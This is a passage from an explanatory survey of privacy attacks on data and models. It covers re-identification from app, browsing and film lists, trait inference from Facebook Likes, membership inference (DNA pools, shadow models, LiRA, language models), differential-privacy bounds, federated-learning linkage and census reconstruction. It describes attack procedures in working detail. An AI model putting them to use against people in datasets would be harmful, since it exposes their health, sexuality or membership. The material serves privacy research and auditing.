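The 98.93% figure is hard to reconcile with the 93% that Gulyás and colleagues isolated in the same data. Their algorithm could use noes and never needed all 50 questions, so it should have isolated everyone with a unique list. Perhaps this test used only installed apps. Yeses alone can't isolate someone whose apps are all on another person's phone too.

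In *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* (2021), Sekara, Alessandretti and colleagues studied 3.5 million Sony phone users in 33 countries, choosing each person before choosing their apps. Four random apps singled out 21.8% of people, while each person's four least popular apps singled out 91.2%. Sekara and colleagues describe the 91.2% as confirming Achara and colleagues' earlier findings. The two figures are close, but the 91.2% is based on each person's rarest apps, while Achara and colleagues' figure is based on combinations of apps drawn at random.

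Both teams tried to predict unicity in larger populations. Achara and colleagues fitted a curve to their app data, and its predictions for slightly larger samples were off by only about one percentage point. They then tested the same kind of curve on location records of a million people. When they fitted it to samples of up to 50,000 people, its predictions for larger samples were off by as much as 60 points. With samples of up to 100,000, the average error was 5 points. They concluded that their app dataset was probably too small to predict unicity among all Android users.

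The larger study gives firmer evidence that rare apps remain revealing. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior*, an earlier version of that study, reports that 96.6% of people in a population of 1 million could be singled out by their five least popular apps, as could 92.7% in a population of 3.5 million. A rough extrapolation suggests the share would be 75–80% among 35 million.

### Features that change over time

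The people in Sekara and colleagues' study used an average of 23 apps in a month but 76 over the year. Their lists gradually changed as they tried new apps and dropped old ones. They were easier to isolate in summer, when more of them used travel, weather and sports apps. The share of people isolated by ten random apps from a monthly list was 11.2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

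The risk also varied by country. In samples of 20,000 people from one country, knowing five of a person's apps, picked at random, was enough to single out 67% of Americans but only 41% of Finns. A publisher who tests data from one country in one month may therefore underestimate the risk elsewhere or at another time.

Sekara and colleagues measured whether people were unique within the data, not whether an attacker could find them again with old information. A person's list of apps may be unique in July, but an attacker who knows only which apps that person used in February may not recognise it.

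Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, tested whether people's most-visited websites are unique to them and stable over time, using data from 2,148 German internet users. For 95% of them, no other user had the same top four sites. The researchers then compared the first and second halves of ten hours of each person's browsing. They could re-identify 60% of people from their top five sites, 80% from their top ten and 90% from their top fifteen. The increase is surprising because the list had to be the same in both halves, and a longer list has more entries that could change.

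They make no claim about stability over months or years. Their features also aren't purely yes-or-no, because ranking a person's websites requires knowing how often the person visited each one.

### Films without ratings or dates

Most Netflix records would have remained distinctive even if the company had published only which films each subscriber had rated, without the ratings or dates. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that few subscribers had rated a set of films similar to anyone else's.

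Even the simulations without dates gave the algorithm exact star ratings, so they don't show whether an attacker could find a record from a few titles alone, or how well a purely yes-or-no attack would do.

Dates matter most for popular films, because knowing that someone rated a popular film reveals little about who they are. If 40% of subscribers have rated a film, knowing that a person rated it supplies only 1.3 bits. The data cover six years, so knowing the date of the rating to within three days would supply about 8.3 bits if ratings were spread evenly over that time. The real figure is lower because many people rate a film soon after its release.

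### Predicting traits from Facebook Likes

Yes-or-no data can also reveal hidden traits. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, made a table of 58,466 American volunteers and 55,814 Facebook Likes, with a 1 wherever a person had liked a page or other item. They condensed the Likes into as many as 100 numbers per person, each summarising Likes that tend to occur together. They then trained simple models to predict traits from those numbers and tested the models on people left out of the training.

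| What the model had to distinguish | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight (men) | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Gay or straight (women) | 0.75 |
| Parents together or separated before the person was 21 | 0.60 |

Kosinski and colleagues say their model, which has an AUC of 0.88, can tell gay and straight men apart in 88% of cases. This means that if you pick one gay man and one straight man at random, the model has an 88% chance of rating the gay man as more likely to be gay. It doesn't mean that 88% of the men the model labels gay are gay.

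In the study, 4.3% of the men counted as gay, based on whom their profiles said they were interested in. With an AUC of 0.88, an attacker could plausibly choose a cut-off that finds 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of straight men. Among 10,000 men, that would flag 344 gay men and 1,914 straight men, so only 15% of those flagged would be gay. A flagged man would still be over three times as likely to be gay as the average man in the study. Kosinski and colleagues point out that a false suspicion can also be dangerous.

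Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages, and the model relied mostly on popular Likes that were only slightly informative, such as "Britney Spears". Features this common could never isolate anyone, but they may still reveal a trait. The overlap between features that makes a person harder to identify is useful here because it connects what people like with who they are.

The models were less accurate for personality. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.17 for satisfaction with life. A correlation of 0.43 means the predictions account for about 18% of the variance in openness scores. But personality questionnaires are imprecise too, and when people took the openness test twice, their two scores had a correlation of only 0.50.

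Later research broadly supports these results, though it also covers other kinds of online activity. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one meta-analysis that found correlations from 0.29 to 0.40 for the five main personality traits, and another that found an average correlation of about 0.3.

Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding these to the socio-demographic information an attacker could otherwise use explained another 6–16% of the differences in income.

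### When ones and zeros are enough

A yes-or-no table is enough to describe the threat of re-identification if it meets these conditions:

- It has many features, and an attacker can learn enough of a person's answers. For N people, the answers should supply about log₂ N + 4 bits after allowing for overlap. An average person then has about a 94% chance of being the only match.
- It is sparse, so most people have a few yeses that are rare.
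- The answers stay much the same between the time the attacker learns them and the time covered by the data.
- The attacker's source and the dataset record the features in the same way, so that a yes in one is usually a yes in the other. If the attacker relies on noes, they must mean more than missing information.

Lists of apps or films often meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the others depends on how old the attacker's information is and where it comes from.

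Yes-or-no features are not enough to identify people when the features are few, common or closely related. Colleagues who all have the same five work apps on their phones cannot be told apart by those apps. Noisy values can also prevent a match, even in a large table, if the attacker requires every value to agree.

Sometimes people differ mainly in when they do something or how much. Every home with an electricity meter uses electricity, so a yes-or-no table of electricity use would contain only ones. The hourly readings might still show which household works at night or went away in August.

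For attribute inference, the features only have to be related to the hidden trait. They don't have to be rare or single anyone out, so a table that is useless for finding a person's record may still reveal their politics.

A publisher can test a dataset by reducing its features to yes-or-no values and attacking the result. If the attack isolates someone, adding dates and amounts can't make that person safer, because an attacker can ignore the extra detail. But if the attack fails, the publisher still has to repeat it with the full data.

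## Whether a person was in the training data

In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker already has a person's record and wants to know whether it was in the data behind a published statistic or a trained model. This is still linkage, but the attacker matches the known record against averages or model outputs instead of rows. A successful attack reveals only whether the record was in the data, but that fact is sometimes secret. For the sleep clinic's patients, being in the data would amount to a diagnosis.

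### Finding one person in a pool of DNA

Geneticists look for the causes of disease by comparing patients with healthy people at hundreds of thousands of *SNPs*, places in the genome where a single letter commonly varies. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that the frequency of each letter among a study's patients can reveal whether a particular person was one of them. Many studies used to publish these frequencies, on the assumption that an average over hundreds of people hid every individual.

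Everyone has two copies of most SNPs, so a person's own frequency for a given letter is 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the letter A makes up 30% of copies in the population, and both of Ana's copies are A. If she is one of 500 patients in a study, her presence raises the expected frequency among them from 30% to 30.14%. Chance differences between the other patients typically move it by about 1.4 percentage points, ten times as much, so one SNP gives almost no evidence of whether she took part. But Ana's presence shifts every frequency towards her own genotype, while chance shifts some towards it and others away. Over many SNPs, her small shifts add up and the chance differences largely cancel out.

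For each SNP j, Homer and colleagues calculate

D_j = |Y_j − Pop_j| − |Y_j − M_j|

where Y_j is the person's frequency, Pop_j the frequency in a reference population and M_j the frequency in the pool. D_j is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the population. The test statistic is the average of D_j divided by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of SNPs.

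In laboratory mixtures of DNA from more than 40 known people, the test identified everyone present with no false positives, even when each person had supplied well under 1% of the DNA. It separated people about as well with 50,000 SNPs as with 500,000. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged close relatives of those present, so an attacker could use a parent's genome to find a child.

Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, worked out how far the method can go. With m independent SNPs and N people in the study, participants and outsiders differ by about √(m/N) standard deviations on the best test. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so the whole genome supplies only about 50,000 independent ones. If the attacker knows the population frequencies exactly, this gives:

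| People in the study | Separation (standard deviations) | Participants found when 0.1% of outsiders are wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.1 | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 0.7 | 0.9% |

Visscher and Hill also found that the original test wrongly flags many outsiders when the reference group is small, because the group's noisy frequencies make almost anyone look closer to the study. In simulations with 1,000 people in the study and 100 in the reference group, a threshold meant to flag 5% of outsiders flagged 99.4% of them. Their own test kept the rate close to 5%, but it identified fewer participants when the reference group was small.

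### How data custodians reacted

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, closed public access to frequency tables from the studies they funded. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) presents five views of the decision. The geneticist George Church wanted researchers to stop promising anonymity and recruit volunteers who accept that their data may become public. Martin Bobrow, another geneticist, supported keeping the restrictions for now and making malicious re-identification a crime. He argued that named genomes held by hospitals and companies were the more important risk, because an attacker must already have the target's genome.

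NIH reopened most of the tables in November 2018. According to Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, the agency knew of nobody who had been matched to a study in this way except in research designed to show that it could be done. Studies of isolated populations or stigmatised traits could still get extra protection. NIH (2025), a draft policy, gives such summary results as an example of data that typically should not need access controls.

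The lack of known attacks is weak evidence, since an insurer who ran one would be unlikely to announce it. Bobrow's point is a better argument for reopening the tables. Another is that large studies, judging by the formula, protect their participants fairly well.

Publishing fewer SNPs also helps protect participants. *A Comprehensive Genome-Wide and Phenome-Wide Examination of BMI and Obesity* studied 6,645 people in Nevada with data from the testing company 23andMe, which allowed public statistics for only 10,000 SNPs. Even if these were all independent and the statistics included exact frequencies, an attacker who wrongly flagged 0.1% of outsiders would find only about 3% of the participants.

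### Shadow models

A model that sorts records into categories usually returns a probability for each category. It tends to be more confident about the records it was trained on, and an attacker can use the difference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, describe this as essentially the same problem as the DNA pool. But the attacker has no simple formula for how one record changes a model's answers, so they proposed learning the effect from imitations:

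1. The attacker collects records similar to the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several *shadow models* on them, using the same method or commercial service as the target's developer, and notes which records went into each.
3. The attacker queries every shadow model with records from its training data and with others, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains a further model to tell the two kinds of answer apart, then applies it to the target model's answers.

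An attacker without data similar to the training data can generate some by starting from a random record and keeping any change that makes the target model more confident.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on records of which of 600 products each shopper had bought. They had Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services train models on 10,000 shoppers, then ran the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members. Its precision, the share of flagged shoppers who were members, was typically 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's, and it missed almost no members. When they used generated data to build the attack, precision against Google's model fell only to 90%. Against a model trained on Texas hospital stays, precision was above 70% for half of the medical procedures the model predicted.

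Much of this success came from overfitting. A Google model trained on people's locations classified all of its training records correctly but only 66% of new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found that a far simpler attack was nearly as accurate. This attack flags a record as training data if its *loss* is below a fixed threshold. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct category.

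### What average accuracy hides

The 94% precision depends on half of the tested shoppers being members. If the attack flags nearly all members, that precision means it also flags about 6.4% of non-members. In a city where 1% of shoppers are in the training data, about 14% of the people it flags would be members.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason not to judge attacks by their average accuracy. It compares an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can reliably reveal whether any particular person was in the training data.

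They found the same problem in a real attack on a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The loss threshold was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where membership should have been most likely. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, none of which had been in the training data. The attack could therefore confidently identify only photographs that were absent from the training data.

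Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the *true-positive rate*, the share of members the attack flags, at a very low *false-positive rate*, the share of non-members it wrongly flags. They use false-positive rates of 0.1% and below. Unlike precision, these two rates don't depend on how many of the people tested are members.

### The likelihood-ratio test

A single loss threshold fails because some records are easier to classify than others. A model will correctly classify a typical photograph of a dog whether or not it trained on that photograph, but it may correctly classify an unusual one only if it did. Carlini and colleagues' attack, *LiRA*, therefore compares the model's loss on each record with the losses of other models trained with and without that record.

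The attacker trains many shadow models, 256 in most of their tests, each on a random half of the available data, so that every record is in the training data of half the models. The attacker converts each model's confidence p in the right answer to log(p/(1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve. For each record, the attacker then fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on it and another to the scores from models that didn't. Finally, the attacker queries the target model and calculates

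Λ = likelihood of its score if the record was in / likelihood if it was out

The test classifies a record as a member if Λ is above a chosen threshold. If the two curves are accurate, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no other test based on the same score finds more members at a given false-positive rate.

Suppose the target model is 99% confident about two photographs, which gives both a score of 4.6, and that every bell curve has a standard deviation of 1:

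| Photograph | Average score if in | Average score if out | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 5.0 | 2.0 | 27 |
| Typical | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.94 |

If a model has the same low loss on an unusual photograph and a typical one, that loss is strong evidence that the unusual photograph was in the training data but no evidence that the typical one was. An attack that uses a single loss threshold would classify both photographs the same way.

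The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, show how little average accuracy reveals about an attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: members found | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

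"Members found" is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) likewise concludes that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves these attacks.

### Language models

Training hundreds of shadow models takes little compute for small photographs but an enormous amount for a large language model. Researchers therefore tried weaker attacks on language models, and some reported an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Many had used text written before the model's training cutoff as members and later text as non-members, so the attack could succeed by recognising newer text. In tests without this flaw, such attacks often did barely better than guessing.

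In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA, a computationally demanding method. When they trained the models in the usual way, showing each text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Model size had no consistent effect. The highest AUC came from a model with 85 million parameters, while the largest model scored 0.553.

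Repetition had a larger effect. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts that a model saw late in training also tended to be easier to identify as training data.

These experiments show that membership inference can work on language models, but usually not well. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading systems, and nobody can afford to train over a hundred copies of one of those to run the same test. An AUC below 0.7 also doesn't rule out a few texts whose membership is easy to detect, for the reason Carlini and colleagues gave. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect a text's membership and how easily they could extract it from the model. A developer therefore can't treat a membership attack's poor performance as proof that a model won't repeat its training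 data.

### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy limits every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Now let S be all the models that would lead a particular attacker to answer "in". If D contains the target's record and D′ doesn't, the probability on the left is the attacker's true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate. So

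true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

An attacker can't be almost certain to recognise members either, by the same argument applied to the answer "out". If δ is zero, the attacker's odds that the person was in the data can rise by a factor of at most e^ε.

| ε (with δ = 0) | Even odds rise to at most | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | at most 0.11% |
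| 1 | 73% | at most 0.27% |
| 4 | 98% | at most 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | at most 99.97% |

With ε at 1, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in a thousand will find fewer than three members in a thousand. With ε at 8, the multiplier is 2,981, and the guarantee allows an attack that finds nearly every member. An attacker who initially thought there was a 1% chance that Ana was in the data could then end up 97% sure.

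The δ term allows for rare failures. A publisher who released each person's full record with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of people. The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it covers single photographs with ε = 1 and δ = 0, someone who contributed five photographs has a guarantee of only ε = 5.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example can change the model at every training step, then adding random noise. Domingo-Ferrer warns that an ε small enough to give a meaningful guarantee can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more, which tempts developers to choose a larger one. A model with an ε of 8 may still resist every known attack, because the bound covers even the most vulnerable record and an attacker who knows all the others. But the developer has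 to test for that resistance, because the bound is too weak at that ε to guarantee it.

### Do these attacks disclose anything?

Domingo-Ferrer doubts that membership inference often matters in practice. Unless the training data cover the whole population, a record that matches what the attacker knows about a neighbour could belong to someone else. If the data do cover everyone, the attacker already knows the neighbour is included and doesn't need an attack.

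This argument is convincing when the attacker knows only a few details. Homer et al. and Shokri et al. assumed that the attacker has the whole record, and hardly anyone except an identical twin shares a person's letters at 50,000 SNPs. But an attacker who knows that much has little left to learn except membership. The attack is therefore harmful mainly when membership itself is the secret, an exception that Domingo-Ferrer accepts.

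Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, turn the doubts into five conditions that an attack must meet together to be a real threat:

- **Sensitive data:** the training data cover a whole population, people who match what the attacker knows share the same confidential value, and the attacker could plausibly know that much.
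- **No overfitting:** the model's accuracy on its training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
- **A competitive model:** its accuracy is within 5% of the best available.
- **Reliability:** at least 95% of the people flagged are members when only 10% of candidates are.
- **Cost:** the attack costs less than training the target model.

They conclude that existing attacks don't meet these conditions on realistic data and models, and that developers who rely on these attacks may add unnecessary defences that make their models less accurate.

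If 10% of candidates are members, LiRA's results at a 0.1% false-positive rate imply a precision of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. But the CIFAR-100 model was badly overfitted, with 100% accuracy on its training photographs and 60% on new ones. On CIFAR-10, lowering the false-positive rate to 0.001% would raise precision to 99.6%, but the attack would find only 2.2% of members.

An outsider may not be able to set the threshold that finely. Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, point out that earlier tests chose thresholds using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. When they chose thresholds from shadow models instead, the false-positive rate differed from the intended rate and precision often fell substantially. Standard methods for reducing overfitting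 weakened the attack further while preserving or improving the models' accuracy. The people the attack flagged also changed considerably when they retrained the models with different random choices.

The tests for overfitting and reliability are reasonable, but the cost condition is harder to defend for small models. Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train one CIFAR model, so training 256 shadow models would take roughly 26 hours on the same equipment. Many attackers could afford that, even though it takes 256 times as much computation as training the target model. The condition is easier to defend for large language models, where the attacks it rules out are too expensive for anyone to run.

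The condition on sensitive data is too strict for the cases that matter most. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer themselves acknowledge that membership can expose someone if a model was trained on data from people with HIV or in addiction treatment. Such data can be dangerous without covering a whole population. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that a worker was in an addiction clinic's training data, and an attack that performs as well as LiRA does on CIFAR-10 flags the worker. The probability rises to about 63%. The attack would miss most of the clinic's patients, but a 63% probability could be enough for the employer to fire the worker.

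Auditing is another strong reason to keep using these attacks. A developer checking its own model knows who was in the training data, so the objection about thresholds doesn't apply. The developer can also use an attack to test a claim of differential privacy, by turning the bound round:

ε ≥ log((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate)

LiRA's result on CIFAR-100 gives a lower bound on ε of log 276, or about 5.6. If someone had claimed that the model was trained with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, this result would have been strong evidence of a mistake. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that such a claim is correct, because a better attack might succeed.

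Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues accept auditing as a use for the attack if the tests are realistic. They found that ranking records by their likelihood ratios gave more consistent results than flagging a small set, although the very top of the ranking still varied between runs. They also suggest using the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data as a warning sign, since it is easy to compute and requires no attack. *RecPS* (2025) applies the likelihood-ratio test to recommender systems to score the privacy risk.

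### Linking gradients to the people who sent them

In federated learning, an attacker may want to know whose data produced an update to the model. *Inference Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest version, in which the server receives a separate gradient from each device before averaging them. Even if a gradient is labelled with a code instead of a name, its features may let an attacker match it to a person, as with a row in a pseudonymised table.

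Suppose phones train a model to sort photographs into ten categories, and the model initially gives each category a probability of 10%. With the usual loss, the gradient for a category's bias is the average probability the model gives that category minus the share of the user's photographs that belong to it. If 60% of a user's photographs are of dogs, their phone sends 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for the dog category. If none are, it sends 0.1. A server operator who has found a named person's photographs online can compute the gradient they would produce and look for the most similar update. The operator can also link one user's updates from different rounds. Phones often take several training steps before sending an update, which makes the calculation less exact, but the update still reflects the mix of categories in the user's photographs.

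*Gradient-Leaks*, by Orekondy, Oh and colleagues (2018), showed on real user data that an attacker with a limited amount of auxiliary data could de-anonymise devices from their model updates. The updates carried traces of how each person takes photographs or creates other data. Adding random noise gave a poor trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Altering the mix of data on each device protected users better, with little loss of accuracy.

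*Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2021) combined this kind of linkage with membership inference. The attacker is the server, which tries to find out who supplied a record already known to be in the training data. It compares the participants' updated models and picks the one with the lowest loss on that record. If the participants are hospitals, this may reveal where a patient was treated.

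Both attacks require access to individual updates. *Secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of many updates to the server, removes that access. It doesn't prevent membership attacks on the finished model.

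## Rebuilding records from statistics and synthetic data, then linking them

Totals and averages can reveal whether someone was included in them, and with enough totals, an attacker can also work out the individual records behind them. Researchers call rebuilding the records a *reconstruction attack*. The rebuilt records have no names, but the attacker can link them to a file that includes names, as with any pseudonymised table.

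### Solving for secret bits

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim set out the standard model in 2003. A database holds one secret bit for each of n people, such as 1 if the person is in debt and 0 if not. An attacker can choose any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. The operator adds noise, so each answer may be wrong by up to E.

Suppose the database covers Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the attacker knows that no answer is off by more than 0.75. The attacker asks about each pair and hears 1.6 for Ana and Ben, 0.7 for Ana and Cleo, and 1.8 for Ben and Cleo. Three bits allow only eight databases, so the attacker can check them all:

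| Ana, Ben, Cleo | Totals for the three pairs | Largest gap from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.8 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 1.3 |

Only the database 0, 1, 1 is within 0.75 of every answer, so Ben and Cleo are in debt and Ana isn't. Rounding the answers would have failed, because no database has totals of 2, 1 and 2. If errors could be as large as 1, three databases would fit. Ben has a 1 in all three, so the attacker could still tell that he is in debt, but could no longer be sure about Ana or Cleo.

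The method works for any number of people if the attacker can ask about every possible group. The attacker picks any database that fits all the answers to within E. For the group of people whose real bit is 1 but whose bit in the attacker's database is 0, the true total and the attacker's total differ by the size of the group. Both totals are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people whose real bit is 0 but who have a 1 in the attacker's database, so the attacker gets at most 4E bits wrong. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, at least 960 bits are right.

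To stop an attacker who asks about every possible group of people in a database, the errors must grow in proportion to n, the number of people. That many questions is impractical, since even 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. But Dinur and Nissim showed that an attacker who asks a manageable number of questions can still rebuild most of the database if the errors are much smaller than √n. Preventing reconstruction therefore requires errors of roughly √n or more, which is about 100 for a database of 10,000 people. An error of 100 matters little in a total for all 10,000, but it would make a count for one street useless.

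Some companies have tried using less noise. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes successful attacks on Diffix, one such family of commercial query systems.

### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau publishes tables instead of answering questions, but each cell is also a total. It published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, which counted 308.7 million people. Many tables covered single blocks, the smallest census areas, and some blocks had only one resident.

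The Bureau had swapped some households' records between places to protect their privacy. When it released individual records, it also limited them to a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It set no such limits on the tables because it assumed that combining people into totals protected them enough.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption for the Bureau in two steps. First, they took 34 of the published tables, treated each cell as an equation, and had a computer find a list of people that satisfied all the equations. One block in South Dakota is simple enough to solve by hand. One table shows that its only resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic, though no single table gives the full description.

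Larger blocks may have more than one solution. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so the Bureau's version proved nothing. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much the solutions could differ. If ages are given in groups, 70% of inhabited blocks have only one solution. Across the whole country, any two solutions could differ in at most 20.1% of records, because the tables fix everyone's sex and age group and leave only race and ethnicity in doubt.

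The blocks with one solution are mostly small and together contain 97 million people, 31% of the population. Even an exact solution gives the records after swapping. Of all the rebuilt records, 91.9% agreed with someone's original census answers when ages were grouped, and 46.6% when the exact age had to match.

In the second step, the researchers linked the rebuilt records to names. They used files of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates that the Bureau had bought from four companies between 2009 and 2011. They matched these files to the rebuilt records by block, sex and age, and gave each matched person the race and ethnicity in the rebuilt record. Then they checked the results against the confidential census answers. They repeated the test with identifying details from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent data.

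| Attacker's data | People matched | Confirmed correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial files | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41% |
| Details from the census | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 78% |

These figures replace earlier ones from the Bureau. The 2021 blog post *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* gives the earlier total for the better-informed attacker as roughly 180 million.

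### How much was guesswork

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had not checked how many matches would occur by chance. They compared this omission to running a clinical trial without a control group. In their simulation, chance alone produced most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

As a rough illustration, suppose there are 140 equally common combinations of sex and age, and someone invents 100 residents at random for a block that has 100 real ones. The chance that a given real resident matches at least one invented resident on both sex and age is 1 − (139/140)¹⁰⁰, or about 51%.

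Abowd and colleagues reply that Ruggles and Van Riper let one record match many people, which inflated their results. The criticism is fair, but the figure in this example falls only from 51% to about 40% if each invented resident can match just one real person.

Race is also easy to guess. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* assigns everyone the majority race of their block and calls this a "simple inference non-attack", because the census is supposed to show who lives where. Abowd and colleagues made a similar guess using the commercial files and were right about 76.3 million people, more than the 68.5 million from the reconstruction. The critics were therefore right that the national total doesn't show a breach.

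Abowd and colleagues argue that the total is the wrong measure. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people identified only as white in 2020, so a guess of "white" is usually right even for a resident who never answered the census. As with other inferences, the measure should be how much a person's own record improves the guess. It improves the guess most for people who differ from their neighbours and are the only ones of their sex and age group in the block, because without their answers the tables would contain no information about them.

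This is how often each method gave the right race and ethnicity, using the commercial files:

| People | Rebuilt records | Block's most common answer | Random guess in proportion to the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone matched | 41% | 46% | 40% |
| Those who differ from the most common answer, in blocks with one solution | 65% | 2% | 17% |
| Those who are also unique by sex and age group | 95% | 3% | 21% |

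Guessing the most common answer is almost certain to fail in the last two rows, because they include only people whose answer is different. The proportional guess is a fairer comparison, and the gap between 95% and 21% is strong evidence that the tables exposed these people.

An outsider couldn't have been 95% sure, though, because the last two rows leave out commercial records that put a person in the wrong block, and the researchers used confidential answers to find the people who differed from their neighbours. The group is also small. In the last row, the attack with commercial files was right for 560,000 people. With details from the census, the group grows to 3.4 million. The attack matched only 2.4 million of them and was right for 2.3 million, although the paper's abstract says an attacker can infer race and ethnicity for all 3.4 million with 95% accuracy.

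An attacker can calculate which blocks have only one solution, so the rebuilt records don't all look equally reliable. This weakens Ruggles's further argument that an investigator would give up on realising that most of the rebuilt data were wrong. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues showed another way to rank rebuilt rows by how likely they are to be real. *Database Reconstruction Does Compromise Confidentiality* (2023), a Census Bureau working paper, described their work as a compelling answer on the risk of publishing many statistics from one source.

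Abowd and colleagues used race as an illustration, though many people don't mind if others know their race. They warn that other tables could reveal that a couple is of the same sex, that a child is adopted, or that a household has more people than its lease allows, but they didn't try to reconstruct those answers.

The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the new system to the 2010 answers, the attack was correct for about 22% of the most exposed group, roughly as often as the proportional guess. When half of all households were swapped instead, the attack was still correct 76% of the time. Differential privacy also makes the data less accurate, and *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023) reports consternation among data users about this loss.

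### Distance to the closest record

Gadotti and colleagues group synthetic data with totals and averages, because the model that generates the records combines information from many people. In 2022, Theresa Stadler and colleagues ran the first systematic test of membership attacks on synthetic tables and found that unusual people were especially vulnerable.

Many developers use a simpler check, *distance to the closest record* (DCR). They measure the distance from each synthetic record to the most similar real record in the training data, then do the same for real records that they kept out of training. The synthetic data pass if they are no closer to the training data than these held-out records are. Developers usually judge this by the closest 5% of each set.

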